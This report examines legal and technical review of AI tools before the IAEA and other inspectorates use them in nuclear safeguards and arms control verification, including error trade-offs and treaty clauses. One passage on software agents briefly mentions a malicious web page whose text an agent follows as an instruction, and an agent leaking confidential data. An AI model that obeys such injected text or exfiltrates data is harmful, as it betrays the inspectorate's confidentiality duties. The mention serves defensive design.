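# Reviewing AI Tools Before They Are Used in Arms Control and Nuclear Safeguards

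## How verification works and where AI is used in it

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an arms control or non-proliferation commitment. Inspectors count and measure items, check seals, review camera footage, and compare what they find with what the state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, now uses artificial intelligence (AI) to process some of this material. This is mostly software trained on examples to find objects in images or relevant documents in large collections. A pre-deployment review is the legal and technical assessment that such a tool would have to pass before anyone relied on its output to judge a state's compliance. No known treaty or agency document sets out a complete review of this kind, although inspectorates already have practices that could form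 parts of one.

### Who inspects whom

Who inspects depends on the agreement. Under the nuclear arms reduction treaties between the United States and Russia, each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. The two countries therefore took turns as the inspecting party, which must be able to trust the result, and the host party, whose sites and secrets are exposed.

In non-proliferation, by contrast, the IAEA is a standing inspector that nobody inspects in return. Most states have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons and have promised not to acquire any. The IAEA checks that they do not use their nuclear material and facilities to make them. These checks are called safeguards. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Many of those states have also accepted an additional protocol, a second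 agreement that lets inspectors visit places the first does not.

### What a safeguards conclusion is

Each year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its findings for the previous year. Its finding about a single state is called a safeguards conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

The strongest conclusion the IAEA draws about a state is the broader conclusion. It means that all declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use and that the IAEA saw no indication of undeclared material or activities, as the United Arab Emirates' news agency, WAM, explains in *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026). The second part is much harder to support because it concerns material and activities that nobody has listed. The European Union told the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group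 of member states that oversees its work, that 75 states had a broader conclusion. The evaluation was still going on for another 63 that have the necessary agreements.

Some states with little or no nuclear material still have the original small quantities protocol, an old form of agreement that gives the IAEA very limited means of checking. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion for these states, so the lack of a conclusion is not an accusation.

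### What goes into it

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists three sources of information: the state, the IAEA's own safeguards activities, and any other relevant source.

Verification starts with the state's own accounts. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps records of its nuclear material, the state reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with what is in the building. For a pond where spent reactor fuel is cooling, for example, the records give the number of fuel assemblies (bundles of rods) and the position of each. Inspectors count the assemblies and use a special viewing device to look for the Cherenkov glow, a faint light that highly radioactive fuel produces in water and an inert dummy would not. Elsewhere they weigh material, measure its radiation,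 or take samples for a laboratory. They also compare the building with the design the state submitted, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes in its safeguards tutorial.

Inspectors cannot stay at the pond, so they leave seals and cameras behind. Seals show whether someone has opened a container or a piece of equipment since the last visit, and cameras show whether someone has gone in or moved fuel. Together they preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from one visit to the next, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. North Korea is the standard example of losing that continuity. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* recounts how the country expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne traces and seismic data.

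All of this mainly concerns what a state has declared. To find what it may have left out, the IAEA uses commercial satellite images, scientific papers, news, trade databases, government records and social media. A satellite image can show new construction at a known site, or a mine the state has not declared. Experts validate this open-source material and information from third parties before combining them with the other evidence. Parada and colleagues note that third-party information has prompted some past investigations of undeclared activities. The IAEA describes its conclusion as the outcome of evaluating all the relevant information together.

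The amounts are large. The table compares the IAEA's figures for 2025 with those it published for 2023. The 2025 figures come from a video the agency showed at the opening of its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
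| In-field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |

The two columns are consistent enough for the second to serve as a guide to scale. Xinhua's claim that the field verifications took place "in 191 states" is doubtful, because that is the number of states with agreements in force, and the IAEA has hardly any means of verification in some of them.

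The amount of field work and the number of seals have held steady or fallen slightly, while the number of satellite images rose by more than half in two years. Camera footage is the largest part of the workload. The 1,400 cameras running day and night produce about 12 million camera-hours a year, although safeguards cameras take pictures at intervals rather than filming continuously. The IAEA has described a core group of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sends into the field. Its January planning paper, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), describes a rising safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints, and these pressures explain the interest in AI.

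### What AI does now, and what is still research

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards brought 30 outside experts to Vienna on 27–29 January 2025 to discuss AI. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, names two uses that already bring gains: reviewing surveillance footage, and finding and ranking open-source information. Most of the other uses it lists are ideas to try.

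In October 2022, *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, an article by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei in the IAEA's magazine, described AI as the basis of the next generation of software for reviewing surveillance footage. Most inspectors presumably did not have AI-based software yet. By January 2025, the department was describing the benefits as current. The software marks the images in which something relevant seems to happen, and the inspector concentrates on those. The IAEA does not say in the summary how much of the footage now passes through the software or how often it errs. Two other uses were still listed for exploration in 2025. Multimodal models, which handle images and text together, might detect unexpected movements, and AI might also predict when surveillance equipment is about to fail.

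There is less evidence that AI is used in spent-fuel measurement. A robotics competition that the IAEA held in 2019 led to a small floating robot that crosses a fuel pond and photographs the Cherenkov glow, and in 2022 the IAEA announced the first successful field test. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei wrote that, as of October 2022, the robot still lacked authorisation, the IAEA's internal decision that equipment may be used in routine inspections. Software that decides from the photographs whether fuel is missing would be a separate tool, and neither their article nor the workshop summary lists it among those in use.

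The basic operation in analysing satellite images is change detection. Software lines up two images of the same place from different dates, compares each pixel or object with its counterpart, and measures the difference. An analyst then has to decide whether the difference is, for example, a new car park or a new ventilation shaft. In October 2024 Parada and colleagues wrote that the IAEA uses AI to analyse open-source information, including satellite images. In the same abstract they named help with satellite images as one of two "more achievable, near-term uses", which suggests that the use at the time was modest. They describe three obstacles: pictures of secret nuclear sites are few and often sensitive, states could take many different routes to a weapon, and experts have to label training images by hand. One idea for action at the workshop three months later was to develop internal benchmarks,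 which are standard tests of how well a model interprets satellite images under safeguards conditions.

Someone may also have doctored the images. Parada and colleagues describe how a Swedish state agency hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields. They expect that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate someone else, and they suggest using AI to detect the forgeries.

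AI has gone furthest in searching documents and reviewing footage. The IAEA runs a system called OSIS (Open-Source Information System) that continuously collects material from the web for analysts to review, tag and annotate. Ordinary search depends on exact terms, so an analyst who does not think of the right word misses the relevant document. According to Parada and colleagues, the IAEA had built two prototypes to improve this by October 2024. One ranked new documents by their predicted relevance, and the other sorted documents by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. A few months later, the IAEA wrote that AI was already helping to identify and prioritise open-source information, but it did not say whether it meant these prototypes or later tools.

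Large language models, a kind of AI that produces text in answer to a question, were at that time more a subject of interest than a routine tool. They sometimes give false answers that sound right. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this problem. The system first finds relevant passages in a chosen library, here the IAEA's own collection, and gives them to the model with the question, so that an analyst can see what the answer is based on. The workshop advised caution. The IAEA reports that false answers are a persistent property of these models and that retrieval does not remove the risk. It recommends considering smaller, more transparent models for finding and sorting text.

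Nearly two years have passed since that workshop, a long time in this field, and there has been little public news since. The safeguards symposium of 9–12 November 2026 would have been the natural place for such news. At the opening, Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, spoke of progress in designing facilities with safeguards in mind, in training, and in inspectors' equipment. Xinhua's report on the opening and WAM's report on the Emirati regulator's participation don't mention AI. However, both reports are short and around 1,000 people attended, so the sessions may still have covered it.

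### What AI may not do, and the two errors

The IAEA is firm in the workshop summary that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions", and that people must keep control of the findings. The summary carries a disclaimer that the views are those of the participants, and the department says that the results will inform its internal policies on AI. The statement therefore describes the department's view and does not bind anyone as a safeguards agreement would.

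Software can strongly influence what reaches a human reviewer even when the human controls the final finding. A tool that ranks ten thousand documents does not recommend a conclusion, but if the analyst has time for only the first two hundred, the ranking determines which ones they read. The same is true of tools that rank footage. This influence can go wrong in two ways.

One error is a missed violation. A state removes fuel from a pond, the software does not mark the pictures, and no inspector looks at them. The IAEA may then give a false assurance, and the state gains time. Other evidence may still reveal the removal, since the accounts, seals and samples do not depend on the camera. But the miss itself alerts no one, and the tool's record looks no worse than before.

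The opposite error begins with a false alarm, a warning when nothing relevant has happened. Most false alarms waste only an inspector's time, but the serious ones survive the checks and become false accusations. The case of Iran shows how much can depend on an accusation, though nobody has suggested that AI played a part in it. Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said man-made uranium particles had been found at three undeclared sites and that Iran had failed to explain them credibly despite years of consultations. Findings like this go to the Board of Governors, and under the IAEA's Statute the Board reports non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A mistaken finding that got that far would harm the accused state and give every other state a reason to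 doubt the next finding.

With a given tool, reducing missed violations usually means more false alarms, because a lower threshold for raising a warning flags more violations and more innocent events. Someone has to choose the balance, preferably before the tool is in use.

### Where the call for a review comes from

A single review that is both legal and technical is a recent idea, at least for verification. In the law journal article *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, Bolat and Saimova (2026) searched state submissions to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, campaigners' papers and the specialist literature on safeguards for recurring demands that could carry over to AI in nuclear disarmament verification. One of these, which they call pre-deployment review and certification, is that systems "must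 undergo technical–legal review before use". To support their list, they cite a 2023 conference paper on the regulatory challenges of AI in IAEA safeguards, in which Cristina Siserman-Gray and colleagues surveyed national AI laws and examined where a safeguards tool might conflict with rules on matters such as privacy and copyright.

Bolat and Saimova also rate how prominent each demand is, and they put review before use at "low–medium" in state submissions, "medium" in the reports of institutions and "high" among experts and non-governmental organisations. The columns are headed "frequency", but they state under the table that the entries are their own qualitative assessment and not a formal count, so the ratings do not measure what states want. The state submissions in their sample also concern weapons that choose and attack targets, and a government's request for legal review of such a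 weapon does not show that it also wants a review of software that sorts camera footage.

Bolat and Saimova themselves apply ideas from the weapons debate to verification, and do some of this explicitly. In the weapons debate, "meaningful human control" concerns the use of force. For verification, they redefine it as control over evidence: people authorise the task and its limits, can step in and stop the system, and formally sign off any machine-made assessment before it counts as evidence or triggers enforcement. This is close to the IAEA workshop's position a year earlier on findings and conclusions, although Bolat and Saimova want a legal standard and the IAEA presented its position as its own view of good practice. In the current law, Bolat and Saimova find implicit agreement on human control, transparency, auditability and data protection, but almost no explicit rules on how to apply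 these principles in verification.

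## Defining the tool's task and what its errors would cause

Bolat and Saimova propose that people authorise a tool's task and its limits. This first requires someone to write an intended-use statement, which describes what inspectors may use the tool for, on which data, who may use it, and what its output may trigger. The statement has to come before any testing, because testers cannot count a tool's errors until they know which answers would be wrong.

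No known safeguards rule prescribes what such a statement must contain, and the nearest models are voluntary. One is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), in which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission call it good practice to describe an AI system's intended use thoroughly, including which functions people keep and whether they can intervene. The paper is about the safety and security of nuclear facilities and states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

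For *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, Murphy and Barr asked 15 specialists in September 2022 to discuss a hypothetical AI system that would search satellite video, social media and public records for signs of undeclared nuclear work. The specialists wanted the IAEA to define such a system's purpose, modes of operation, inputs, outputs and interactions with users, partly because IAEA staff change often and newcomers need to know what the tool is for. Murphy and Barr limited this first round to participants from the US Department of Energy, so it doesn't show what other governments would want.

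### What the statement has to contain

The task statement for a verification tool would start with the question the tool answers, which must be narrow enough to have a right answer. No camera software can answer the inspectorate's question of whether the state has diverted fuel. Haddal, Hayden and Frazar (2018), in *Autonomous Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Safeguards*, show how easily the two questions get mixed up. In one of their scenarios, software counts the fuel assemblies visible in a factory hall, the inspector finds that the number matches the operator's declaration, and nobody does a physical count. But the software has only counted objects that look like fuel assemblies, which could include dummies with no uranium in them.

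The definition next lists the input data and the types of site. According to the conference paper *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, uses vary so much between types of facility that developers must train or adjust a model for each task. The three regulators give the example of camera software that watches for fire in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may be unlike any in the training pictures. An entry such as "spent-fuel ponds" may therefore be too broad if all the training pictures came from one kind of pond.

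The entry on users should specify who may run the tool and whether they may change it. Safeguards footage is too sensitive to send to outside firms for labelling, so *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* proposes that inspectors adjust the model as they review footage. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, a team that includes IAEA staff, have built software for this kind of interactive training. This is a sensible response to a shortage of data, but an inspector who retrains an approved tool may turn it into a different tool that nobody has approved.

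Two more fields record what the tool may output and what that output may trigger. The same alarm could lead to a second look at some pictures, a letter to the state, or an inspection. The absence of an alarm also needs an entry, because it becomes part of the evidence that nothing happened if inspectors treat unmarked footage as checked.

The last field covers failure. A crash is obvious, but a tool may also keep producing answers from a camera with a fogged lens, which is harder to notice. The statement should therefore name the conditions under which the tool must return "not reviewed" instead of "nothing found", and the people who will then do the work by hand.

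### How deep the review should go

Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying how bad a failure would be by how likely it is. For AI, reviewers have no figure for likelihood at this stage; the three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component fails. Reviewers can still ask how much a wrong output would change, and whether a person would notice the error before it took effect.

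The regulators sort AI systems in a similar way, by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. If a failure could do serious harm but people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators call for a robust checking process. If people cannot check it in time, either the AI has to work or a sturdier system has to contain the failure.

A tool's autonomy is an imperfect guide to whether anyone would notice its errors. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyzes maintenance records for a power station's turbine and identifies work that the operator could cut. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and strains its safety systems. A person may have approved every cut without foreseeing these effects. In verification, errors can be just as hard to notice with a tool that has no autonomy, because the tool can leave something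 out of a list.

It also helps to ask both questions separately for missed violations and for false alarms, since the answers often differ. It helps to ask them for each part of a large system too, because a single grade for the whole system can hide differences between the parts. The participants in Murphy and Barr's workshop rated the imaginary system as medium impact on average, but they rated the parts that read social media and public records as high, because of personal data, fake profiles and people who share a name.

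### Four tools compared

**Ranking footage for a human.** *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, describes a tool of this kind that Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is now introducing. The centre, which is the European Commission's research service and developed the tool, says it cuts the events for manual review by 98% and still finds everything that matters. That leaves inspectors about 20 of every 1,000 events to open. A false alarm among the 20 takes an inspector a few minutes to check. If the tool wrongly dismisses one of the other 980, nobody looks at it. The review of the tool can therefore check false alarms lightly but must check misses thoroughly. Inspectors can find some misses by opening a random sample of the dismissed events, although a sample will seldom catch a rare one.

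A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium and uranium. The material moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so inspectors cannot count it the way they count fuel assemblies, and a state might remove a little at a time over many months. Haddal and colleagues imagine an AI tool for this problem. It learns from instrument readings taken during normal operation, then monitors the part of the plant where plutonium and uranium are separated. When the readings pass a threshold, an alarm triggers an inspection. In the scenario, inspectors take samples, find other small differences in the amounts of solution, and suspect a slow diversion. They then inspect further and talk to the operator.

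The method in the scenario is a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around normal data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. Shoman and Cipiti explain in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Nuclear Safeguards* (2018) that it needs no examples of misuse. This is a great advantage because hardly any exist. The drawback is that an alarm shows only that something is unusual, and the cause may be a theft or a faulty instrument.

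In *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020) extended the idea with a different technique, in which one algorithm predicts what a step in the process should produce and another tests whether the gap between prediction and measurement is abnormal. They report very good results when systematic error, such as a scale that always reads slightly high, is under control. They also found that the algorithms can be more sensitive than traditional statistical tests to how errors are represented.

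A false alarm brings inspectors to the plant. The state knows about it immediately, and the suspicion may outlast the visit, but the samples give the inspectors a chance to discover the mistake. If the tool misses a diversion, no inspectors are sent, which matters more because the tool is meant to reduce the number of days they spend on site. Haddal and colleagues add that an adversary might manipulate the training data or the input. A state that was already diverting material during the "normal" period would train the tool to treat diversion as normal. This tool therefore needs a much deeper review than the footage tool. An inspectorate could reduce the consequences of a false alarm by having an analyst check the instruments before anyone travels, though this would take time.

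For a language model that searches documents, how deep the review goes depends mainly on what the model is allowed to output. If it only lists documents, an analyst can open them and check whether they are relevant. If it writes a summary that goes into a state's file, an invented sentence could influence the evaluation long after anyone remembers where it came from. A reasonable limit is that no sentence from the model enters the file until an analyst has read the source behind it. This limit doesn't catch documents the model failed to find, so the review should test for omissions even when the model is only allowed to list documents.

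**A classifier that identifies warheads.** Suppose a future treaty requires two states to dismantle warheads, and a device measures the radiation from a closed container to decide whether there is a warhead inside. The measurement could reveal how the weapon is built, so the host party will want an information barrier, which is a set of hardware, software and procedures that reduces the secret measurement to an agreed, non-secret answer. Here the inspector sees only yes or no. If the tool wrongly answers yes, a state could hand over a dummy, get credit for dismantling a warhead and keep the real one. If it wrongly answers no, an honest state could appear to be cheating. The inspector cannot detect either error from the output, because the barrier hides everything else. This tool needs the deepest review of the four. It also needs a justification for using AI at all, since the three regulators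 advise engineers to choose the simplest technology that does the job and warn that some failures would be so serious that using AI would be hard to justify.

### Why software agents need stricter limits

All four tools take an input and return an output. A software agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through other programs. It may search the web, open files, run code or send messages. A fixed classifier's mistake is a wrong label on a picture, but an agent's mistake can be an action, which may be complete before anyone checks it.

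Participants in the IAEA's 2025 workshop saw AI agents as a way to automate repetitive work, but called for strong protections against unauthorised access, data manipulation and unintended behaviour. They also noted that agents are non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different steps on different days. A test therefore covers only some of what an agent may do.

Network access makes this worse. An agent could send confidential data out, and a malicious web page could contain text that the agent follows as an instruction. Even ordinary searches can reveal information. If an agent looks up an obscure company fifty times in a week, whoever runs the website it uses may guess what the inspectorate is investigating.

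For an agent, the intended-use statement also needs a list of permissions: which files it may read, where it may write, which outside addresses it may contact, and which steps need a person's approval. Ordinary software should enforce the list, because the agent may mishandle an instruction just as it may mishandle any other input. This follows the regulators' advice to limit what goes in and out of an AI component with conventional systems, so that trust depends on the whole system. The IAEA already has a secure "airgapped" network, which has no outside connection, and its January 2026 planning paper lists processing documents in many languages on that network among the abilities the agency wants to strengthen. An agent confined there could not leak data to the web, but it could still damage internal records if it had permission to change them.

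### The spent-fuel pond case

The tool and figures in this example are invented. A power reactor stores its spent fuel in an indoor pond under IAEA safeguards. Two fixed cameras each take a picture every ten minutes, for a total of 25,920 pictures in 90 days. The fuel is so radioactive that it can leave only in a heavy shielded cask, which a crane lowers into the water. Loading takes many hours, so a cask should appear in many pictures. The operator must declare every cask movement to the inspectors, and the violation they worry about is an undeclared movement.

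The pond tool is a fixed image classifier that runs on an IAEA computer with no network connection. Its intended-use statement could read as follows.

| Field | Entry for the invented pond tool |
|---|---|
| Question answered | Does this sequence of pictures show a cask in or beside the pond, or the crane carrying a load over the water? |
| Input data | Pictures from the two cameras, after the IAEA has confirmed that they are unaltered |
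| Site types | Indoor reactor ponds of the one design used in training and testing |
| Users | IAEA inspectors with training on the tool; they may not retrain it or change its alarm threshold |
| Permitted output | A mark on a sequence, with the camera, time and a score; the tool deletes nothing and gives no opinion on compliance |
| What the output may trigger | An inspector examines marked sequences and compares them with the operator's declarations. Unmarked footage counts as reviewed only after the inspector has viewed a random sample of it |
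| Failure | Missing, dark or blurred pictures, and all pictures from a period when the software failed, get the label "not reviewed"; an inspector examines them by hand |

The first entry also defines what counts as an error. Marking a declared cask is correct, even though the state has done nothing wrong. Marking a worker pushing a trolley is a false alarm and wastes a few minutes. If the tool fails to mark an undeclared cask, it misses a violation, and the inspector probably couldn't tell from the tool's output. Most of the testing effort should therefore go into misses, with the number of examples needed worked out at the measurement stage. The sample of unmarked footage also helps only if inspectors review it properly, which should be tested separately.

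### The objection that review takes too long

Inspectors have to keep working through the footage without the tool during a review, and approval can be slow. The IAEA's floating robot for fuel ponds was still awaiting authorisation about three years after the competition that led to it, although it is unclear how much of that time the approval process took. AI also changes faster than nuclear institutions do. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes the three regulators as acknowledging that the pace of AI development is "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes. By the time a long review approves a model, its developers may have already replaced it.

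Participants in Murphy and Barr's workshop warned that their method would become untenable if it was too burdensome to carry out. They suggested introducing it in steps, starting with what the IAEA already does well. The IAEA's own workshop also advised starting small instead of waiting for perfect solutions.

The depth of review can depend on how serious the consequences of an error would be. A tool that only lists public documents might need a short test and regular spot checks, while a warhead classifier might need years of work by both parties. Defining the task narrowly also saves time, because the reviewers of the pond tool need to test only one pond design and one question. The IAEA can ask for more later.

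Skipping the review may not save much work. Haddal and colleagues warn that a proposed system of robots for counting fuel canisters could take more work than manual verification, because people would have to check its findings, clear false alarms and maintain it. Skipping the review also has a political drawback. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, expects some states without nuclear weapons to be wary of new tools for checking on them while the nuclear powers make so little progress on disarmament. Such a state could easily argue against a tool that nobody had properly reviewed.

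Sorting tools by consequence has a weakness, however, because people who want a tool quickly have a reason to describe its task as minor. They might say that it only ranks the footage, even though inspectors may never watch the footage ranked lowest. Someone outside the project should therefore judge how serious the tool's errors would be. They should also compare the tool with the way people do the job now, since a tired inspector looking through 25,920 pictures will miss things too.

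## Checking that the verification agreement permits the tool

Once reviewers have an intended-use statement, they can check whether the inspectorate has the right to use the tool. For the IAEA, that right depends on its agreement with each state. Most of these agreements follow two model texts, one from 1972 and one from 1997. Neither mentions AI, but both contain clauses on new technology, which reviewers have to apply to AI tools.

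### Which agreement applies

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Its template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The template's clauses bind a state only when an agreement containing them enters into force. The IAEA's agreement with Iran, for example, repeats the template's paragraph on new technology almost word for word.

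The second model text is the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it and lists 144 states, plus Euratom, with a protocol in force at the end of 2025. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed one but not brought it into force. Where the two texts conflict, the protocol prevails. The legal basis for the same tool can therefore differ from state to state.

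Reviewers also need the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed and usually confidential documents that set out how the procedures work in a particular state. The IAEA and the state can change these by agreement without amending the treaty. They matter a great deal for a camera tool because they specify which equipment the IAEA may install.

### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement allows

Paragraph 4 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development and to avoid "undue interference" in its peaceful nuclear activities, especially in the operation of facilities. Software that analyzes images in Vienna doesn't itself interfere with a plant, but responding to its alarms might. If every false alarm led to questions for the operator and a halt in fuel handling, the combined interference could be undue even if each request was reasonable.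 So there is a legal as well as a practical reason to estimate the number of false alarms before using a tool.

Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The main exceptions let it share information with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the work requires. Uploading inspection footage to a commercial AI service would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A search tool inside the IAEA could also conflict with it if any analyst could search the files of every state.

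Paragraph 6 provides the text's best support for using AI. It requires the IAEA to take "full account of technological developments" in safeguards and to make every effort to be cost-effective. It lists statistical techniques and random sampling as examples, and it refers to what "present or future technology permits". The drafters evidently expected methods to change. But the duty to take account of new technology doesn't cancel the duties in paragraphs 4 and 5, so a tool that saves time by exposing a plant's secrets would still be unlawful.

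Paragraph 74 allows the IAEA, during inspections, to examine records, make independent measurements, check instruments, and use surveillance and containment, which covers cameras and seals. It also allows "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", and an AI tool would most obviously fall under this clause. "Objective" suggests a result that doesn't depend on who is using the method, which suits a fixed classifier better than a language model that may answer the same question differently the next day. "Demonstrated" means that somebody must have shown that the method works, but there is no rule on who must see the demonstration. "Technically feasible" is a low standard that even a classifier that misses one cask in five would meet.

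Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy for the amounts of material in its technical conclusions. There is no matching rule for judgements about pictures, so a reviewer who wants an accuracy requirement for a camera tool has to write one.

Paragraph 74 doesn't require the Board or the state to approve a new method. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that the United States told the protocol's negotiators in 1996 that the Board had approved new technologies under INFCIRC/153 only twice.

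### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol allows extra visits, called complementary access. Under Article 6, inspectors on these visits may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors, among other activities. At most locations they may also use other objective measures if these are technically feasible, the Board of Governors has agreed to their use, and the IAEA has consulted the state.

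These conditions were a compromise. The IAEA's staff first proposed relying on paragraph 74 again. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted each new measure to require the agreement of the state concerned. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states had to become familiar with a technique before they could trust its results, an argument they could repeat today about AI. Germany proposed that the Board approve new measures, so that the same ones would apply everywhere. New Zealand feared that waiting for the Board would cause delays, and Greece thought requiring approval would burden the Board with technical details.

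Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the Board "agrees" to a measure if it reviews it without objection, even if it takes no formal decision. The state has a right to be consulted but no veto, except where the IAEA itself picks an undeclared location for environmental sampling and the samples don't settle the matter. The IAEA then needs the state's consent for any measure beyond looking around and using radiation detectors. The US Department of Energy funded this history, and a state that lost the argument in 1996 might read the record differently.

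It may be unclear whether Article 6 permits some AI tools. For example, an inspector might carry a radiation detector that uses a neural network to identify the material. The IAEA could argue that this isn't a new measure, because the article already allows radiation detectors. A robot that explores a building and chooses where to measure on its own looks much more like a new measure, and the IAEA would be wise to take it to the Board before using it.

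Article 9 shows how states can provide for a technique that isn't ready. It concerns wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil over a large region to look for traces of secret nuclear work. Belgium objected to a binding text whose full consequences nobody yet knew. The United States replied that treaties often provide for future possibilities, and the IAEA's staff pointed out that the clause would make a later amendment unnecessary. Under the final text, before the IAEA can ask for access, the Board must approve both the technique and the procedures for using it, and the IAEA must consult the state. For an AI tool, approving the procedures would be more useful than approving the technique, since the same model can be harmless in one procedure and intrusive in another.

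States with a protocol send the IAEA long declarations about buildings, mines, research and future plans. Under Article 4, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify them. This rule applies to complementary access visits, so it probably doesn't restrict analysis at a desk. The IAEA's 1996 explanation supports this reading, because it told states that the agency would evaluate their declarations together with all other available information, although the protocol did not provide for systematic verification. Software could therefore probably compare every declared building with a new satellite image each month, even though that is systematic in the ordinary sense. It would risk breaching Article 4 if each mismatch automatically produced a request for a visit.

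The same article requires the IAEA to give its reasons for access in writing. If there is a question or an inconsistency, the IAEA must let the state explain before drawing any conclusion. A state can explain a new building beside a declared workshop, but it can't respond to a software score of 0.93. A tool used to choose new places to inspect therefore has to show an analyst what it found.

### A new method, or a new way of reading the same pictures?

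Suppose inspectors have reviewed a camera's pictures by eye for years, and the IAEA now wants software to pick out the important ones. If the software is a new method, the IAEA needs the demonstration paragraph 74 requires. If it is only a faster way to review pictures the IAEA already lawfully holds, no clause in the agreement seems to require anything.

There is a good case for the second view. Paragraph 74 allows the IAEA to "make use of" surveillance, and looking at the pictures is part of using a camera. The agreement doesn't require a person to do the looking. In May 1996, the IAEA's staff sent the Board a legal evaluation that sorted proposed improvements by the clause that allowed them. The staff placed unattended equipment and remote data transmission partly under the clause on other objective methods, but placed better methods of analysing information under paragraph 90, which deals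 with reporting results and conclusions to the state. This suggests that they saw analysis as part of reaching a conclusion, not as something inspectors do to a state.

The negotiations over the protocol support the same conclusion. Brazil proposed that a state be allowed to send a representative to follow the analysis of samples from its territory. The IAEA's staff doubted that this was workable, and nobody raised the idea again. If states have no right to watch a laboratory analyse their samples, they probably have no right to approve the software that sorts their pictures.

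But environmental sampling is also the best example for the opposing argument. Wiping a surface with a cloth is trivial, but states worried about how much a laboratory could learn from the cloth. The 1996 evaluation treated sampling as a use of the clause on other objective methods even where inspectors already had access. An algorithm can similarly make old pictures more revealing. If it worked out a plant's production rate from a crane's movements, it would produce information the state never meant to provide when it accepted a camera to watch fuel.

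Classifying the software as only a reading aid would also exempt it from the sole quality test in paragraph 74. That test is in the clause on other objective methods, which requires a demonstration that the method works. The software would be exempt even if inspectors never looked at the pictures it dismissed.

The Board has not publicly settled the question for AI, and no tribunal is known to have considered it, which fits the lack of explicit rules that Bolat and Saimova describe. The reading-aid view seems right for software that is used to answer the same question from the same pictures as the inspector did and leaves the decision to the inspector. It is weaker if the tool infers something new or replaces a step that the Subsidiary Arrangements describe.

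The IAEA can avoid depending on this argument by carrying out the demonstration anyway, keeping the results, and telling the affected states what the tool does. Its lawyers might worry that consulting states would look like admitting they have a veto, but there is a precedent for consulting without conceding one. When the IAEA (2014) explained its state-level approaches, which are plans for applying safeguards in individual states, it promised to consult each state as it developed and carried out the plan.

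A state that still objects can ask for consultations, take the matter to the Board, and finally demand binding arbitration by a panel of three. It cannot use arbitration to challenge a Board finding that the IAEA is unable to verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. The state therefore has good reason to raise objections to a tool early, and the IAEA to hear them before the tool contributes to such a finding.

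### Software at headquarters and equipment at the site

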